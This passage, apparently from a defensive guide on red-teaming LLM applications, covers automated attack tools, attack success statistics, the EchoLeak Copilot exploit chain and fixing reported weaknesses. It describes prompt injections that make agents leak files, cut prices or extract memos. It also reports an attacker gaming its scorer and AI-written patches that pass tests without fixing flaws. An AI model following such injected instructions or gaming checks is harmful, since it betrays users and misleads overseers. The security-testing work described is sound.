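Microsoft's red team developed the Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT) alongside its own operations and released the code for anyone to use (*PyRIT*, 2024). A tester chooses a goal, then combines ready-made prompts, converters that rewrite them, attack strategies and scorers. In some strategies, a second language model reads the target's reply and writes the next message, so the attack changes during the conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation.

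NVIDIA's garak, also open source, is closer to a ready-made set of tests. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) gives the example of a product team that has just launched an internal chatbot when the security team asks whether anyone has tried to jailbreak it. The developers can use garak to run a probe, a set of attacks of one kind, against their model.

Scanning the model behind the email assistant would show how the model handles common jailbreaks. To learn whether a stranger's email can make the assistant send out a contract, the developers have to connect the scanning tool to a test copy of the whole application and set it to put each attack in an incoming email.

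The scorer can be the hardest part to get right, because a model can claim to have sent a file when it hasn't, or send one without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four automated tools and judged success from the target application's records rather than the tools' verdicts. The email assistant's developers could do the same by putting an invented contract with a unique reference number among the test files. The assistant would fail the test if that number appeared in an outgoing message or web request. Since an attack might disguise the number, the assistant should also fail if it contacts any address it has no reason to contact.

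### Where the tests fit in the build process

Many product teams have a build server that runs automated tests whenever a developer submits a change and rejects the change if a test fails. For the email assistant, the server could first test the ordinary code, for example by checking that file search blocks access to another employee's documents. One try is usually enough for such a test, because the same code normally gives the same result for the same input. The server could then send the assistant a few dozen saved attack emails. A longer run with many repetitions could happen overnight.

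Automated tools are quick and cheap to run. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the average run took between one and just over two minutes, depending on the tool, and PyRIT's own use of a language model cost less than two cents a run.

The team should decide beforehand what counts as a failure. If one saved email makes the assistant send out the invented contract once in 40 tries, a developer in a hurry may rerun the test and get a pass. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the failed run should block the change even if a rerun passes.

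### Why one clean run proves little

A model can respond differently to the same email each time. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the attack work at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| How often the attack works | Chance of seeing it in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 150 tries |
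|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | More than 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 53% |

If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has a more than 80% chance of never seeing it work. The same problem arises when testing a repair. Even if the repair did nothing, the attack would have a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row.

A success rate of 2% per attempt is realistic. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a site where people practise attacking language models. Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. The success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. At 0.03%, a tester would need about 10,000 independent tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

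The tries are more likely to be independent if each starts a new conversation. The formula describes only one attack, so sending the same email 150 times reveals little about an email with different wording. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore treats the number of distinct techniques that work and the overall success rate as separate measures. With time for 300 tries, the team might do better to send 30 different emails ten times each, then repeat any that came close to working.

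### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

Saved attacks also go out of date, because developers train new models to refuse them. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), researchers recreated several published attack techniques and tried them on newer models, and all 40 attempts failed. They suspected that the exact wording mattered more than the general technique, and that their versions resembled attacks the models had learned to reject, so they didn't conclude that the models were safe.

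An attack that adapts to the target's defences can succeed where a fixed set of attacks fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested GPT-5 Mini in simulated workplaces where it could use tools. It resisted every attack from a standard fixed set. The researchers then ran a search program in which another language model kept rewriting earlier attacks based on their results. The program succeeded in 75% of cases, and in half of those it needed no more than 58 attempts.

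Researchers used several methods to defeat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Earlier tests had found success rates near zero against most of those defences. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks as a baseline, because a real attacker who knows about a defence will try to get around it.

The email assistant's developers should still test it with their saved emails, which can show that an old weakness has come back. But passing those tests isn't evidence that a new attacker would fail.

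### Comparisons of people and machines

On Crucible, users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. But users chose their own methods, and the more skilled or persistent ones may have been more likely to automate. Users also tended to automate the harder challenges, which would have made automation look worse.

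Mulla and colleagues had to infer who had used automation, partly from the number and timing of messages. They worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and makes one of the four tools that Zhou and colleagues tested.

People did better than the search program in a competition that Nasr and colleagues held, with cash prizes and more than 500 participants. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison was uneven because many people could attack the same scenario, while the program had one run at each, with up to 800 attempts. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

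A much stronger automated attacker appeared in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections by setting it against models that were learning to resist them. They tested it on scenarios from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

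Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so the 13% doesn't mean people had become worse since the earlier competition. GPT-Red could also test drafts on the target before submitting an attack. Without that access, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched people. It did considerably better with access.

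GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers and sets prices. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel a customer's order.

This is strong evidence that a machine can write an injection for a known target and goal better than most people can. But most product teams can't use GPT-Red. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released neither the model nor the details of its training, and that existing trained attackers found no successful attack on the most advanced models.

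### What the available tools find

Zhou and colleagues tested PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode's service, all of which a product team can obtain. They prepared 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications, including a coding agent, a trading agent and a banking assistant. In each scenario, the tool had to make the application break a security rule. Each tool attempted every scenario three times.

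PyRIT, Promptfoo and Dreadnode each succeeded in 25.4% of runs, and DeepTeam in 21.0%. PyRIT and Dreadnode each broke 15 scenarios at least once, and all four tools together broke 18, so using all four added only three more. Four scenarios were each broken by only one tool in a single run, so luck may account for some of the difference between the tools.

One of the applications was an email agent called Inbox Zero. Its results show how uneven a tool's coverage can be.

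| What the attack made the email agent do | Successful runs out of 12, all tools combined |
|---|---|
| Send phishing emails | 12 |
| Leak secrets from earlier emails | 11 |
| Leak private information from its knowledge base | 1 |

A developer who ran any one of these tools would have found the first two problems. Only Dreadnode found the third, in one of three runs.

The tools might do better with more time. When an attack had to arrive in outside material, such as an email, each run allowed only one injection, but a real attacker can send as many emails as they like. Most of the applications used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, so newer models might resist more of the attacks. No human testers took part. Some of the 28 scenarios that the tools failed to break may be impossible to break, but a specialist might break others quickly. Zhou and colleagues warn that when a tool finds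 no weakness, this shows only that it failed under the conditions tested.

### AI agents and ordinary software flaws

AI has become much better at finding flaws in ordinary code. In *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, writes that most AI-written reports sent to open-source projects in 2025 were probably worthless, but that in 2026 they usually point to a real bug. Aas doubts that human researchers would now do better at reducing the vulnerabilities in a body of code, although the AI reports often misjudge how serious a flaw is. These are a practitioner's judgements rather than measured comparisons.

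Aas recommends using AI to check all existing code and then every new change. The email assistant's build server could run the checks on new changes. An AI reviewer could plausibly catch a flaw like the one in the shop chatbot, whose lookup function never checked who owned the order it was fetching.

A design flaw is harder to recognise from the code. Each of the email assistant's functions may work as its developer intended, even if the combination is dangerous. Whether the company can accept that risk depends on what the files contain and who can email its employees, and the code may not include either fact.

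Tests of ThreMoLIA showed that a language model can help if it has a description of the design, but they used only practice applications. Better evidence would come from giving an AI agent the code and documents of several real LLM applications and comparing its findings with specialists' findings.

### What people still contribute

Someone has to decide what an attack should achieve. OpenAI's staff gave GPT-Red its three goals for the vending machine, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. In training, GPT-Red also received a goal and a fixed place to put its attack. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

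*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports a similar difference in the instructions that organisations write for human red teamers and for AI agents. Human red teamers can use their judgement to plan an attack from a description of the setting, while AI agents need detailed directions on the method.

Tools can also overlook how people use an application. In one run on the banking assistant, Promptfoo planted an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant chose the attacker as the person to pay. The attack stopped when the assistant asked the user to confirm. Promptfoo's instructions had mentioned this step, but its attack did nothing to get past it.

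People's advantage over automated tools in combining weaknesses is shrinking. Microsoft's red team wrote the prompts for its attack on an application's internal functions by hand. In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, Promptfoo got one office agent to obtain a confidential memo from a second agent that the attacker couldn't contact. The first agent refused at first, but Promptfoo used the agent's objections to revise the request and had the memo's secrets by the fifth message. But the researchers had already chosen the memo as the goal and put the attacker in the right group chat. A specialist new to the application would have had to discover that route.

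Other weaknesses lie outside what a prompt-writing tool tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by using the lengths of the pieces of text sent over the network. The leak was in how the replies were sent, not in the model, so no collection of prompts would have revealed it.

People also have to judge results that an automatic scorer can't. Microsoft's testers still need experts to judge answers about medicine or weapons. Even a scorer for a simple goal can give misleading scores. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such tricks.

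### Why red teamers held back from the tools

Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about automated tools. Eleven had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available. They described the tools as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One said that some harmful content still needed human review.

Newer tools only partly address these complaints. GPT-Red is capable, but the red teamers couldn't use it. The tools they could use may miss most of an application's weaknesses, but they are cheap enough to run often.

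Automated tools have improved most in accuracy on security tests that can check an application's records. A program can establish whether a contract was sent outside the company without interpreting tone. Most of the people in Ren and colleagues' study tested for harmful content, where there is no such record to check. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement because red teaming has no standard definition of success.

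Fitting a tool to a product still takes work. Zhou and colleagues had to write software to connect each of the four tools, prepare test data for each application and define success separately for every scenario. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study wanted experts in different fields to write the first examples for a tool to build on. Another had already tried something similar on a small scale, using ChatGPT to turn a few good examples of false information into many versions for testing, and the rest of the team adopted the method.

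### Who writes, runs and reads the tests

A product team can automate most of the repetitive testing, as long as people choose the goals and check the important results. For the email assistant, the team might divide the work as follows.

| Test | Who writes it | Who or what runs it | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attacks and permission checks | Developers, using attacks that the red team has found | Build server, after every change | Developers |
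| AI review of new code | Security team writes the instructions | Build server, after every change | Developers, with a security engineer to judge severity |
| General scan of a new model | The tool's makers | Machine-learning engineers, before changing models | Machine-learning engineers and the security champion |
| Attacks that adapt to the assistant | A specialist sets the goals, and developers connect the tool | Automated tool, before each major release | Red team first, then developers |
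| Search for unfamiliar weaknesses | Specialists | Specialists, with tools to help | Red team and experts in the subject |

The developers can do the work in the first three rows with occasional advice. The fourth row needs a specialist for perhaps a few days, mainly to choose goals that matter and make sure the scorer can detect when they have been met. In the fifth, the specialist may examine the application's network traffic or find an entry point that the tests missed.

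Someone should also read a sample of the attacks the scorer marked as failures. If the assistant tried to send a contract but the test mail server was down, the log might record a failed attack even though only the outage stopped it.

A firm with no specialists could hire one for a few days to set up the fourth kind of test. It would get more from this than from having the specialist type prompts into the assistant by hand, because its developers could then repeat the test without help until the design changed.

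## What decides whether a reported weakness is fixed?

A tester can prove that a stranger's email makes an assistant send out a contract, and the assistant may still do it six months later. To fix the weakness, somebody has to reproduce the attack, agree that it matters, work out which part of the product to change, and accept the change's drawbacks for users. Work on the fix can stall at any of these steps.

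### How many findings companies repair

Most of the available figures come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. According to Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), 32% of the findings from its tests of LLM applications were serious, meaning high or critical risk. Customers had resolved only 21% of these, compared with 69% of serious findings across all its tests. A year later, the share resolved for LLM applications had risen to 38.4%, but was still the lowest of any type of test. The share for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026).

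Cobalt benefits when readers worry about weaknesses, and its figures cover only its own customers, though an outside research firm analysed the 2026 data, which came from more than 16,500 tests over five years (Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026)). The gap between LLM applications and other software is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. But part of the gap may be due to timing. Cobalt began testing LLM applications only in 2022, so more of those findings are likely to be recent, and customers have had less time to fix them.

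Cobalt's chief technology officer attributes unfixed weaknesses largely to faults inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves (Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). But this can't be the whole explanation, because the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of LLM applications was SQL injection (19.4% of findings across all severities), which developers can fix without help from a model provider. Prompt injection was far more prominent in the 2026 data, at 37.6%, but customers can still remove the functions that make it dangerous.

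Customers in Cobalt's 2025 report took 19 days on average to fix serious LLM findings, faster than for any other type of test, but this average leaves out the findings they didn't fix. A company that repaired one finding in a day and ignored nine others would have an average of one day. The figure rose to 36 days in 2026, and Cobalt suggests that customers had moved on from easy repairs to harder ones. That is plausible, but the two years may not be comparable because Cobalt calls the 19 days a mean in one publication and a median in another.

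Cyentia Institute also uses a half-life, the time a company takes to resolve half of its high-risk findings. This measure takes account of neglected findings. Across all kinds of software, the half-life was 10 days at the best companies and 249 days at the slowest tenth. The fast and slow companies started with about the same share of high-risk findings.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose an email containing a prompt injection works on 6 of 40 tries. A developer who receives the email with a note saying "this leaks contracts" might try it three times, and would have about a 61% chance of seeing no leak. The developer could close the report in good faith. A usable report therefore has to describe the test conditions as well as the attack.

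| Part of the report | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The test copy built on 3 March, with the provider's dated name for the model |
| Prompt and settings | The full system prompt, the temperature (which controls how much the model's wording varies) and the list of functions switched on |
| Attack | The complete email as a file, and the employee's question, "What needs my attention?" |
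| Tries and successes | 40 tries, each in a new conversation, of which 6 succeeded |
| Effect | An invented contract reached an outside address, and the employee saw an ordinary summary |
| Evidence | The assistant's log of each function request |
| Suggested severity | Critical, because the employee only had to ask for a summary |
| Suggested owner | The developers of the sending function |

Naming a likely owner in the report helps even if the tester guesses wrong, because a developer who receives somebody else's problem has a reason to pass it on, while a report without a name can wait in a shared queue. If the finding is a harmful answer instead of a leak, the tester should also cite the rule in the company's content policy that the answer broke.

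Recording the model version matters most when an attack stops working. Microsoft reports, alongside its continuing work on defences, that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in Copilot. An attack can stop working because of such defences or because the provider changed the model, in which case the next change might make it work again. When the report includes the version, developers can repeat the attack on the old model, if it is still available, and find out whether their own repair stopped it.

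### Agreeing on severity

A tester and a product manager may agree that an attack works but disagree about whether to delay a launch to fix it. They can settle this more easily if the company chose a severity scale before they had a finding to argue about.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced an extension of the company's existing scale to weaknesses that arise from AI. Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. It rates weaknesses that expose information through the model's answers by how confidential the information is. The scale gives these results for the email assistant.

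| Finding | Rating on Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send out a contract, with no click by the employee | Critical |
| The same email works only if the employee clicks a link | Important |
| One employee can recover another's confidential question to the assistant | Important |
| Somebody extracts the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
| The assistant produces hate speech | Open to investigation, but without a severity rating |

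Microsoft (2025) treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. An injection that only makes the assistant write its summaries in rhyme would be embarrassing but wouldn't qualify. Microsoft would also reject a report of a leaked system prompt. That position is more debatable, and a tester could well report such a leak, because OWASP includes it in its list of ten risks. A company that keeps passwords in its system prompts should treat a leak as serious and store the passwords elsewhere.

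The scale doesn't specify how often an attack must succeed. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, but lets the people who assess reports decide whether a 1% success rate deserves a lower rating than a 90% one. A stranger can send the same email many times, so a low success rate is a weak reason to downgrade the theft of a contract.

Two organisations can also score the same facts differently. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both said an attacker could exploit the 2025 Copilot flaw over a network, without an account or any action by the user, but one scored it as critical and the other as high (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*). If a company allows seven days to fix critical findings and thirty for high ones, it needs to decide in advance whose score to use.

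Safety findings are harder to prioritize because Microsoft gives harmful content no severity rating. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security teams use for ordinary software. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). The scale might help a company compare a jailbreak with a data leak, but many harmful answers, such as a callous reply to a grieving user, involve no jailbreak.

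### Working out what to change

A team can agree that a result is bad and still not know what to do about it. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who evaluated LLM products in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Most used models from other companies, and 17 of the 19 had trouble turning test results into improvements.

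Some results were too vague to act on. One team tested a chatbot with a user who found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism, but couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the whole structure of the conversation. Other results were precise but hard to trace to a cause. A poor score could come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the retrieval of documents or some combination, and one participant asked which of these to change.

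Nobody had decided beforehand what a bad result would lead to. One participant's team measured groundedness, or how well the documents given to the model support its answer. When the participant asked whether the team would withdraw the product if it scored badly, nobody answered. Another participant described the response when testers report a problem late without offering a solution: "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later."

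van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies, based partly on what the more successful teams did:

- Before building each component, write down how it is most likely to fail, how the team would notice and what it could adjust.
- Keep a record of what the team observed and changed, and ask experts to explain why an answer is wrong as well as marking it wrong.
- Change one thing at a time and measure the effect before changing anything else.

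The study covers evaluation in general, and many of the problems involved accuracy or tone. Participants described their own work, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks, which may have attracted people especially interested in evaluation. Nobody has tested whether the remedies lead to more fixes.

A security finding can be easier to trace, because the email assistant's log records which function sent the contract. The developers still have to decide whether to change the model, the prompt, the file search or the sending function. Changing one thing at a time would help them learn which repair worked, but it is too slow if the assistant is already leaking contracts. In that case they should switch off everything that could be involved, then restore the functions one by one and repeat the attack after each.

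### EchoLeak, from report to repair

A repair can take a long time even when the finder has a working attack and the company takes it seriously. One example is the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which used a flaw that Aim Security named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The dates below come from Reddy and Gujral and from *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025).

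| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim reports the attack privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft discovers further problems around the flaw, then deploys a full fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory, and Aim publishes its research |

Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that this was very slow for a flaw of this kind. He said one reason was that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about the vulnerability and its remedies. This is the finder's account, and Microsoft didn't explain the delay in the statement Goldman quotes.

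The search for the right teams is plausible because the attack required several kinds of weakness. Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), describes a chain that relied mainly on prompt injection but also used traditional flaws.

| Weakness | Where it lay |
|---|---|
| A classifier missed an injection that read like a normal request to the employee | A separate machine-learning component |
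| Copilot followed an outsider's instructions while it had internal data in its prompt | The model, and the way the application filled the prompt |
| A filter for outside links missed some ways of writing them | Ordinary software |
| A Microsoft service on the list of permitted sites would fetch an outside address | Ordinary software |

Reddy and Gujral describe repairs only to ordinary software. Microsoft began stripping certain links and images out of content from outside the company, and reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Microsoft told Goldman only that it had updated its products and was adding more layers of defence, so it may also have retrained the classifier or the model.

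Starting with the ordinary software made sense. An attacker needs every step of a chain like this to work, so the developers can stop the attack by reliably blocking any one step, and images are much easier to block than injections. The model's weakness remains, though, and could become dangerous again if attackers find another way to get data out.

Microsoft's advisory called the flaw "AI command injection", according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. If a company sent every finding with a name like that to its machine-learning engineers, they would get a problem that someone else could fix faster. Customers couldn't have fixed it themselves, because as far as Ravia knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

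### Repairs that reduce the risk and repairs that remove it

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A stronger system prompt or an injection classifier is probabilistic, while blocking all outside images is deterministic if the block has no gaps. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they exist, but nobody has found a deterministic way to detect injections.

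When a team can close a finding depends on whether the fix is meant to block the attack entirely or only make it less likely to succeed. If an email assistant's developers block outside images, even one image getting through means the fix has failed. If they rewrite the system prompt instead, the attack's success rate might fall from 15% to 1%, and the company still has to decide whether to accept the remaining 1%.

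Deterministic repairs often have drawbacks for users. If Copilot ignores outside messages, it may leave out information the employee needs. Microsoft acknowledges a similar drawback when a feature waits for the user's consent, as Copilot does after drafting an email in Outlook. A product manager who objects to such a repair has a legitimate concern, and the developers may be able to address it with a narrower restriction, such as requiring approval only for messages to people outside the company.

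A repair can also be too narrow. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that images could carry data out of a Microsoft product, the company blocked that method and took similar steps against other methods, such as certain untrusted links. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every reported weakness. The EchoLeak attack got past the link filter by writing the links differently, which shows how difficult it is to find them all.

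Developers who ask a language model to write the repair need to take particular care to check that the patch does more than block the example in the report. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in ordinary software. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, but developers should still check their patches.

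### An owner, a deadline and a test

Each finding needs one named person responsible for closing it. A responsibility matrix can identify that person, but they also need the authority to order the repair. The IBM developer with a flaw in another team's tool didn't have that authority. When the weakness is in the provider's model, the person responsible should still be someone at the company using the model, who can report the weakness to the provider and limit the model's access in the meantime.

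Deadlines should depend on severity. For LLM applications, it makes sense to set one deadline for limiting the damage and another for the repair, because developers can often disconnect a function long before they can make it safe. The times below are illustrative.

| Severity | Limit the damage within | Finish the repair within |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 day | 14 days |
| Important | 7 days | 30 days |
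| Moderate | 30 days | 90 days |
| Low | No separate limit | The next planned release |

Companies often miss their deadlines for fixing security weaknesses. The median company in Cobalt's data takes 39 days to resolve a high-risk finding in any kind of software, while many companies aim for seven (*Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report*, 2026). In the accompanying survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The head of security should therefore check the age of each open finding instead of asking managers whether repairs are on schedule.

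The developers should turn the finding into a repeatable test before they start the repair. They save the attack email, the employee's question and a rule for recognising when the attack has succeeded, such as the invented contract reaching an outside address. Then they run the test on the unrepaired assistant to confirm that it can detect the leak. Otherwise, a later pass might only mean that the test never worked. They should also add several reworded versions of the email, because a filter that recognises only the tester's exact words would pass the original test but stop almost no other attacks.

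It helps to link each test to the requirement it protects. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study did this, so that a failed test immediately showed which requirement the product no longer met. For the email assistant, the requirement might be "text from outside the company can never cause a message to be sent". A developer who sees the test fail a year later will then understand why it matters, even if everyone who worked on the original finding has left.

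### Accepting a risk

Companies leave some weaknesses unfixed because no available repair is acceptable to them. If an assistant summarises strangers' emails, a stranger will sometimes manage to distort the summary. The only certain remedy is to stop summarising those emails, and many companies would reasonably keep the feature instead.

Companies often leave weaknesses unfixed without deliberately choosing to. Cobalt attributes some unfixed LLM weaknesses to "conscious or unconscious tradeoffs" between security and speed, particularly when security staff join a project late. Someone looking at an open finding in a queue can't tell whether a manager has considered it carefully or nobody has read it.

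A short written record makes the difference visible. For the distorted summaries, it might contain:

- the weakness and the worst result the company expects, such as an employee missing a deadline or trusting a false message
- the measured success rate, with the date and the model version
- the limits that make the risk tolerable, for example that the assistant can't send anything or load outside images
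- the manager who accepted the risk, who should be senior enough to answer for the harm
- the date on which the acceptance expires, and the changes that would end it sooner.

The last item matters because the decision depends on the product at the time. If the developers later connect the assistant to the company's payment system, a distorted summary could lead the company to pay a false invoice, and the old signature shouldn't cover that risk. The saved test should also stay in the build process, reporting the success rate without blocking the release, so that the manager learns if a new model raises the rate from 1% to 30%.
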